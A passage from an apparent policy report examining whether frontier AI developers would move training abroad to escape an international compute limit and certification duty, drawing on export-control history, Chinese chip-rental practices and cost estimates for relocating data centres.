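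Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the arms export rules, or just under $600 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association put lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion (SpaceDaily, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*), or about $2 billion a year. Both figures depend on guesses about contracts that American companies might have lost anyway, and the companies had an interest in a high number.

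The burden was uneven. The trade association's summary of a CSIS study, in AMSAT's *Report released on harmful ITAR effects to US space industry*, emphasised the harm to smaller suppliers, which needed exports to recover their research costs. But in a larger Commerce Department survey published in 2014, 74 percent of respondents did not use the export control system for space products, according to slides by Nelson. Many of them presumably had nothing to export, but the survey answer does not distinguish them from others that may have given up on foreign customers because of the rules.

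In 2014, the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, though it kept the ban on sending them to China. Market share since then is a poor measure of the change's effect, because SpaceX began building thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network a few years later.

The satellite export rules appear to have helped foreign rivals, but none of the main American manufacturers moved abroad to escape them. Setting up a foreign subsidiary would have helped little, because the parent company would have needed a licence to send it the designs. CSIS quotes Robert Gates, then defence secretary, as saying in 2010 that European companies selling satellites free of American controls were also attracting some of the best scientists and engineers. Nobody seems to have counted how many they attracted.

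### Encryption written abroad

Software is much easier to move than a satellite factory. Until the end of 1996, the United States also treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies could readily export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as trying every 40-bit one. Foreign customers knew the exportable versions were weak. American software companies predicted that these customers would buy elsewhere and that programming jobs would move abroad as a result.

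In its 1996 study *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, judged that the market affected by the controls was plausibly worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and likely to grow. This figure referred to sales at stake rather than sales already lost, and the Council warned that the cost was hard to estimate with any confidence. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit products easy to export.

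Some American companies had encryption software developed abroad. In 1997, Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell strong encryption written by a Russian company, Elvis+. In 1998, Network Associates, which owned the encryption program PGP, had a Swiss company produce an international version from source code that had left the United States legally as printed books. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers whose encryption software was already popular.

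All three companies kept their headquarters and most of their engineers in the United States. The rules also restricted Americans from helping foreigners develop encryption, so a company could not send its own experts to an office in Sydney and had to find foreigners who could do the work without them.

Foreign competitors were growing too. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Buyers therefore had alternatives, but the count doesn't show whether American controls created them. Many countries had their own cryptographers and would have produced some of these products anyway.

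In a rare example of personal risk under the controls, federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, for about three years after the program spread overseas. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. He was the person most exposed to prosecution and he stayed in the United States throughout, though one programmer is not much evidence.

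In late 1996, the government transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and began allowing 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. From January 2000, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. This removed most of the reason for writing encryption abroad before anyone could tell whether the few experiments with doing so would have become normal practice.

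### RISC-V's Swiss address

RISC-V is a free instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Companies around the world design chips that use it, and until 2020 an American non-profit foundation managed the standard. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which barred Huawei from getting most American technology without a licence. Foreign members of the foundation worried that access to RISC-V might be restricted too.

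The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters in November 2019 that members would be more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the United States. The foundation completed its move to Switzerland in March 2020. No export rule had restricted its work, so it was responding only to what the US government might do later.

This is the only one of the four cases in which an organisation moved its legal home, but hardly anything else moved. The foundation had a small staff, and most of the engineers who wrote the standard worked for its member companies, which stayed where they were. The published standard was already outside export controls, because the rules exempt published technology.

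The RISC-V foundation's new address offered limited protection. In 2023, several members of Congress called for restrictions on Americans who work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. Such a rule would apply to American engineers and companies wherever the foundation had its office. An AI developer could likewise register in a non-party country, but if its chips and staff stayed behind, a national law on training would still apply to them.

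### Chinese developers and rented chips

Since October 2022, the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. In November 2023, it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that this still covered their foreign subsidiaries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore could not buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them from someone else.

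Renting was legal because nobody exported anything to the Chinese customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 directive on Claude departed from this approach. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

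By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Its sources said that offshore training had increased steadily since April, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. Companies typically leased data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms.

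The individual deals vary greatly in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 B200s, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia through a company called Aolani (w.media, *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*). *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance also rented more than 2,000 in Norway.

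Tan notes that 2,300 chips are far too few to train a new frontier model. They would still be more than enough to exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If one Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, INF Tech's chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two days, and ByteDance's 36,000 could do so in just over three hours.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total by adding up reported projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. It converts every chip to H100 equivalents based on peak speed.

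| How Chinese companies get computing power | Estimate in H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

Rented chips make up about 36 percent of this total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents and thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power available to rent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher than ChinaTalk does, at a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. On either set of figures, Chinese companies used several ways around the controls at once, including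 moving training abroad.

Not all the rented computing power replaced work that would otherwise have happened in China. Alibaba opened a data centre in Malaysia to serve local companies in the late 2010s, years before the chip controls. Many other Chinese firms store data from their overseas shopping and video services there, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). A count of chips abroad therefore overstates how much training the controls displaced.

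ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. This is probably wrong, because chips that train a model together must exchange data quickly, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. The Irish Times report describes training done this way. A more serious obstacle is that Chinese law stops companies from moving private data out of the country, so customising a model with a Chinese client's private data has to happen in China.

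Developers can take other training data abroad. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who took hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained models on restricted chips there. The finished model can then run on Chinese-made chips in China. Asia Times quotes Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, as saying that the controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

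DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and was working closely with Huawei on Chinese chips. With enough chips at home, it had little reason to go abroad, which supports the view that the others moved to get chips and not mainly for cheap land or electricity.

Chinese developers moved training out of China, the target of the controls, rather than out of the United States, which imposed them. That difference matters for the comparison with an AI agreement. The developers were not escaping prosecution either, since most of the legal risk fell on the companies that supplied the chips. The case shows that developers can run training abroad on a large scale without moving their staff, but not that American developers would leave the United States to avoid a duty.

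### Closing the rental route

The US government began to restrict large-scale offshore training directly about a year after the first reports of it. In January 2026, BIS began requiring companies seeking to export H200 chips to China to list remote users based in China and several other countries. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use as an export and allow criminal penalties for cloud companies that break the rules.

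On 16 November 2026, BIS issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

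The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in around 15 days. The threshold may suit a rule aimed at the largest Chinese models, but it would leave large gaps in an agreement as strict as the draft.

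Before the rule appeared, some Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas chips because they feared new restrictions, the Business Times reported on 12 November in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). But by 13 November, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia, according to banking executives quoted in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

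Malaysia had a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent, or RM123.5 billion, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes an unnamed former project manager who thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. That was one person's guess a week after the rule, and operators with few Chinese customers may barely be affected by the rule.

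The Malaysian government told data centres to follow the American rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Under those rules, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tougher licensing, and Malaysian data centres depend on American chips.

Early signs suggest that some of the work will return to China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to four people quoted in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Beijing had already been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so the rule is not the only cause. Tan warned in May that blocking Chinese companies from renting chips abroad but not in the United States would encourage them to train there, where BIS has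 less power because the chips have never been exported.

### When the work moved

Customers could abandon American satellites because European companies already made good ones. Buyers of encryption could likewise turn to foreign cryptographers. Chinese developers had no equally good source of chips at home, so they went abroad to use Nvidia's. A control is therefore more likely to strengthen foreign rivals when they can already offer a close substitute, and the longer it lasts, the more time others have to catch up.

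Whether the regulated company itself leaves depends more on how easily it can move the work. Satellite makers had factories, specialised staff and designs that they could not export freely, and they stayed. Encryption companies could buy code from a small team abroad. The RISC-V Foundation had little to move except its registration. Training a model falls in between, because chips and a power supply are hard to move, but a developer can rent computing capacity from an existing data centre in another country.

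Controls were also easier to get around when only one country applied them. European governments did not treat communications satellites as weapons, so European manufacturers could sell them to China without the restrictions that American manufacturers faced. In December 1998, the United States persuaded 32 other countries to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they applied the agreement unevenly, and Washington largely abandoned its own limits just over a year later.

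AI chips are a partial exception. The United States imposed the November 2026 rule alone, but other countries have followed it because they need American chips. One country can enforce a control abroad as long as it dominates something that everyone else needs. That advantage can shrink, as it did in the satellite industry when foreign manufacturers learned to build the parts themselves.

A limit on training would give a developer more reason to leave than export controls gave satellite and encryption companies. Those companies could still build any satellite for an American customer or sell strong encryption at home, but a developer could not train a model above the limit for anyone.

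### Licences, prison and signatures

None of these cases isolates the effect of the threat of prison. Satellite exporters who wilfully broke the Commerce Department's rules could already go to prison before satellites moved to the arms list in 1999, and so could encryption exporters after 1996, when their licences became easier to get. The biggest change in both industries was in how hard it was to get permission. If fear of prosecution had caused the loss of satellite orders, the loss should have begun before the 1999 move.

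That move did introduce something like a signature duty, since the State Department requires an empowered official to sign licence applications. But it also made licensing stricter and brought control over foreign satellites that contained American parts. Those changes would matter to a customer in Beijing or Paris, who had no reason to care which American employee signed the form.

The lending freeze in Malaysia is closer to what critics of certification fear. Banks stopped financing projects before BIS had published a rule. They feared losing business rather than going to prison, but an officer who cannot tell what a future prosecutor will count as knowledge might react the same way. BIS added to the uncertainty by including statements about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. A data centre operator that believed it had followed the law in 2025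 now cannot be sure the government agrees.

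## Whether frontier training could move outside an agreement

A developer would gain by moving its training to a non-party country only if the duty were a greater burden than the move, including the chips, money, staff and customers it would lose. Moving is far more expensive when the data centre already exists than when it has yet to be built, since building it abroad may cost little more than building it at home.

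A developer could keep its headquarters, staff, chips and models at home and build only its next data centre abroad. Developers already based in non-party countries could also grow faster, as European satellite makers did, and a ban on leaving would not prevent that.

### The cost of moving one data centre

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Tech Jacks Solutions quotes an Epoch estimate from May that the site cost $35 billion.

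*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries. In its model, a US site is worth about $10 billion over its life and earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Ten such sites would earn about $2 billion a month. This is only a rough guide to what a site like New Carlisle earns, because the model assumes Nvidia chips and New Carlisle uses Amazon's own.

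Suppose a developer moves a site of that size. It finishes the new buildings before it switches off the old ones, but the chips still sit idle for three months during shipping and installation, which costs $6 billion in revenue. If buildings, power and cooling made up a quarter of the original $35 billion, replacing them costs about $9 billion more. The move therefore costs around $15 billion, not counting any loss of employees or customers.

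The certification duty costs much less than moving. In the strict-enforcement example, a signer with a 1 in 200 chance of prosecution for each certificate had an expected cost of $600,000 a year. Paying two signers that much extra would cost $1.2 million a year, which the site earns in under half an hour. If lawyers, auditors and better records brought the total to $20 million a year, the duty would cost $240 million over 12 years, about one-sixtieth of the cost of moving.

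A founder might fear prison far more than a hired officer does. If the founder considered prosecution as bad as losing $5 billion, signing four certificates a year would have an expected cost of $100 million a year, or $1.2 billion over 12 years. That is far less than the $15 billion cost of moving, but a founder with 10 percent of the shares would bear only $1.5 billion of that cost. A founder who feared prosecution slightly more and controlled the board might choose to move even if it was against the other shareholders' interests.

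For a new data centre, only the difference between the two locations matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that how soon a project starts running affects the return more than electricity prices or taxes do. On average, this takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 24 in the United States, before any delay from the war in Iran. A three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $178 million. At that rate, the delay would cost a site the size of New Carlisle about $1.8 billion, more than seven times the cost of the certification duty.

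| Choice | Extra cost of going abroad | Worth it to avoid a duty costing $0.24 billion? | Worth it to escape a training limit costing $30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an existing site of about 1,000 megawatts | About $15 billion | No | Yes |
| Build a new site abroad that opens three months later than one at home | About $1.8 billion | No | Yes |
| Build a new site abroad that opens at the same time | Close to zero | Yes, if the duty does not apply abroad | Yes, if the limit does not apply abroad |

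The $30 billion is an invented figure for the profit a developer expects from models it could not legally train at home. The table also assumes that the developer is free to move its chips and money abroad. A data centre would keep much of its value with the limit in force, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets operators keep running existing models under supervision.

Delay could affect where developers build even if the certificate itself hardly does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States and the UAE as the most attractive of the ten countries they compare, but an extra year's wait would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If new American sites had to stand idle until inspectors had registered their chips, that wait could push more construction abroad than the threat of prison would. They warn that their model is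 better for showing such trends than for giving exact figures.

### Where the computing power is

The draft agreement assumes that the United States and China would both join and lead it, so most of the world's AI computing power would be inside it from the start. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share of new capacity reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

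The largest sites are even more concentrated. China has three of the top 60, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The five largest sites that Epoch expects by 2028 are all American, and the biggest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site.

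A developer that moved to a country outside both the United States and China would therefore struggle to find enough chips to compete at the frontier, but could easily find enough to break the draft's limit. Liang reports that the world's largest AI data centres have the capacity of about 12 million H100 chips, or 27 percent of the world total, which implies a total of around 44 million. If 18 percent of that is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world has the capacity of about 8 million H100s.

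A country with one-thousandth of those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half, but would need about four years to reach 10^27, the highest limit among the proposals for a ban. A strict limit would therefore require nearly every country with a modest data centre to join, while a looser one could work with far fewer members.

The location of a chip does not show who uses it, because many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not own most of the chips they use. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end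 of 2025. If OpenAI or Anthropic left the United States, it could take the chips it uses there only if their owners agreed to move them.

Foreign rivals would be the bigger worry if China stayed out of the agreement. Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models in Epoch's database. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But by the end of 2024, DeepSeek had already trained a model with three times the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. If the limit applied to American developers but not Chinese ones, the frontier would move to China even if no American company relocated.

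### The argument that American developers cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the American government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American control completely. Such a company could not keep renting computing power from American cloud providers, because the government could order them to cut it off. It would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

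Export controls already cover the chips. Shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner does not sell it, and the president can tighten the controls without a vote in Congress.

The government could block transfers of money and model weights under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions involving a foreign country or national if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have interpreted that condition broadly, and almost any relocation would require some dealings with foreigners. The courts ruled against President Trump's use of the act to impose tariffs, but Redwood Research distinguishes that use because a tariff is a tax, not a ban.

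Breaking either law can lead to prison, so an executive who tried to move a company to avoid the small risk of signing a certificate would take on a much larger risk.

The company could not leave secretly either. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. If it abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, Washington could press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to refuse its orders. International banks that want to do business in the United States would have to refuse it too. Its former employees would have only what they remembered, and Redwood Research doubts that would be enough to compete.

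The essay also compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and predicts that the president would block even a move to an ally. The United States has already pressed allies to restrict chip exports to China and comply with US sanctions on Iran. Redwood Research concludes that developers can no longer use the threat of leaving to bargain over regulation.

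The legal part of this argument is stronger than the political part, because the powers exist and presidents have used them, while the public reaction is a guess. If the United States joined an agreement, its government would have another reason to use those powers, since a departing developer would undermine the agreement. If it did not join, the same powers would help keep the largest developers outside the agreement.

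### Chip sales, the Gulf and other objections

Critics of the Redwood argument point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, so it may be less protective than the essay assumes. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and make other countries rely on American technology. The government can also stop the sales later, but would find it hard to bring back a company that had left. This is a good reason to expect the government to block a whole company from leaving, but it does not rule out new data centres abroad.

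The Gulf is the main example of a place where frontier training could move. In May 2025, President Trump agreed to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE and to help build data centres there, including the largest AI campus outside the United States. The Cipher Brief reported a worry that American companies might eventually build data centres in the Gulf instead of at home. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supported working with both countries, provided that safeguards stopped them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

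Redwood Research expects that even a gradual move abroad would provoke the US government. The Gulf deals are evidence against this, because the government negotiated them itself. A developer could place more of its training there each year without appearing to leave. The United States would keep some control, since the chips need American licences and wear out or become obsolete within several years. But if the UAE stayed outside an agreement, the verifier would have no right to inspect the chips there.

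The Gulf also has drawbacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract attacks from adversaries who want to harm a rival. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE would fall from the top two to fourth place if war delayed projects there by a year and a half.

Another objection is that American export rules did not clearly cover model weights when the essay appeared. The June 2026 directive on Claude has weakened that objection by applying export controls to two named models.

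A company could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting chips in the United States. Its legal home would change, but the training would still happen where inspectors could see it.

Researchers are the hardest people to keep within an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A few hundred people can emigrate without exporting any chips. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French developer Mistral in 2023, and the American government did not object. Mistral has not caught up with the largest American developers, which supports the view that expertise alone is not enough to lead. But a company of its size can easily train a model with more than 10^24 operations.

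### What developers did after threatening to leave

No frontier developer is known to have moved its training because of AI rules, though developers have repeatedly warned that such rules would drive them out. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin the same year, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

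Companies have sometimes withheld products. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator, then restored it with clearer privacy notices and an age check. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

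GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, though regulators could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study ended.

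These figures cover where companies sell models, not where they train them. Moving a data centre is harder to reverse than delaying a product in France. The study does show that companies value large markets. They released almost nine in ten models in the EU without delay, and in the first five months of 2026 they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model there. An agreement could use companies' interest in large markets to keep developers inside it.

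OpenAI and several trade groups predicted that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. SB 53 has since taken effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. In 2025, OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving the state because of political resistance to the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The company denied planning to leave, and in October promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

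SB 53 was never likely to move any training. The largest data centres were already in states such as Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, where developers had gone for land and electricity. The law applies to the developer wherever it trains, so training at a new site in Nevada would still be covered. Its fines are also small, which gives a large developer little reason to move.

Elon Musk carried out a threat to leave California. In July 2024, he announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas, citing a California law about schoolchildren's gender identity. The following month, he supported SB 1047.

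Palantir's move of its headquarters from Denver to Miami, announced in February 2026, is weak evidence of whether a frontier developer would move training abroad. Palantir sells data analysis software to governments and companies and is not a frontier developer, and it moved only its headquarters, within the United States. Critics of AI regulation could cite the move as a warning because Colorado had passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, but the law had not yet taken effect, and the company's short announcement gave no reason for the move. Palantir had also moved its headquarters from California to Denver in 2020, when Colorado had no such law.

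None of these rules limited the size of the models developers could train. The record suggests that paperwork and modest fines do not lead developers to move training elsewhere, but it cannot show how they would respond to a ban on their most valuable projects.

### Duties that follow the company

A country can apply the duty to its companies wherever they train. American regulators have no jurisdiction over an overseas data centre, as Lawfare notes, but American law can still bind the company that uses it. Since October 2022, for example, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to help China's most advanced chip factories, even if they send no American goods.

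The draft agreement requires each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training limit, but it does not say whether that includes a company's foreign subsidiaries. The draft is clearer about forbidden research, which parties may not fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three countries would have to stop its part of the work.

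A national law could copy that rule for training and require the certificate to cover every run by the company and its subsidiaries anywhere. An officer who lived in California would then face the same criminal risk for a run in Abu Dhabi as for one in Indiana. The company could no longer avoid the duty by training at a new foreign site, as in the last row of the table.

The threat of prosecution for false certification would not work well against an officer who had also moved to a country outside the agreement. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and that country would probably have no crime of false certification. The United States would also struggle to enforce the duty against foreign researchers who went home to work for a foreign company.

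### Chips and customers

Restricting chips would also affect developers that had never been inside the agreement. Under the draft, parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other, and would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. Sales of other advanced chips to non-parties would need authorisation.

Parties to an agreement could restrict the supply of AI chips to non-parties for now, because a few companies dominate production. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The restriction would take several years to have its full effect, because a non-party could keep using chips it already had. It would also be much weaker if China stayed out of the agreement and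 sold its own chips.

A developer in a non-party country could still rent chips located in a party country. The draft allows this because inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, but Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could ban such rentals, along with remote access to AI models, if necessary. Banning rentals might backfire, because inspectors can see a foreign developer that rents chips in Texas, and a developer that cannot rent has more reason to smuggle chips or help build a rival supply chain.

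Parties could also make certification a condition of selling AI services to their citizens. The EU's AI Act already applies to a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $30 billion over several years by leaving the agreement, but would lose $10 billion a year in profit from customers in party countries. After three years, the lost profit would cancel out the gain.

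This would work best against a commercial developer that needs customers in rich countries. It would do little about a project that a government funds for military reasons. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone could download the model and run it privately.

An agreement could also limit the share of its computing power that a company may place abroad. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required American companies to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An agreement could set a much higher share but count all party countries as home. Developers could then still build in Finland or Canada if those countries had joined, which would make the rule easier for companies to accept.

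### Pressure on countries that stay out

Beyond trade restrictions, the draft would let parties impose sanctions or visa bans, freeze assets, or appeal to the UN Security Council if there were credible evidence that a non-party, or a company in one, was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run of 2 × 10^24 operations could in principle justify such action.

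The draft acknowledges that using force could escalate a conflict, and governments might well hesitate to bomb a data centre in a friendly country. But the threat could deter investors even if nobody carried it out. A bank would be reluctant to lend $35 billion for a site that the world's two strongest military powers had reserved the right to destroy.

The draft also offers countries a reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would struggle to obtain either the chips or the equipment to make them. Joining would probably be the better choice for a country that wants the jobs and income from data centres but has no plans to train frontier models. It would appeal less to a country that hoped to attract the developers of forbidden models.

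### What the signature adds

The threat of prison would rarely decide whether a developer leaves the agreement. In the example, moving the existing site costs $15 billion and the certification duty costs $240 million. With or without the duty, the developer wants to move if the limit costs it $30 billion and stays if the limit costs it $5 billion. The duty changes the decision only if the limit costs between $14.76 billion and $15 billion. The frightened founder is an exception, because fear of prison can outweigh a cost that falls mostly on other shareholders.

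The certification duty could matter more to a developer that was planning to cheat. Without it, the developer might stay in its home country and hide a forbidden training run there. If the duty made hiding the run too risky, the developer might look for a country outside the agreement instead. Some extra attempts to leave could therefore be a sign that the duty was working. These attempts would also be easier to detect than a hidden run, since a data centre the size of New Carlisle cannot be moved unnoticed.

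The certification duty would most clearly affect moves between countries that had both joined the agreement. One party might imprison an officer for a false certificate while another only fined the company. Both would have the same training limit, so the penalty would be one of the few differences between them. If a new data centre could open equally soon in either country, that difference could decide where the developer builds it. The verifier could still inspect the site, so the only harm would be a weaker deterrent against lying. Parties could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum penalty, or by making the certificate signed at the company's headquarters cover its training everywhere.
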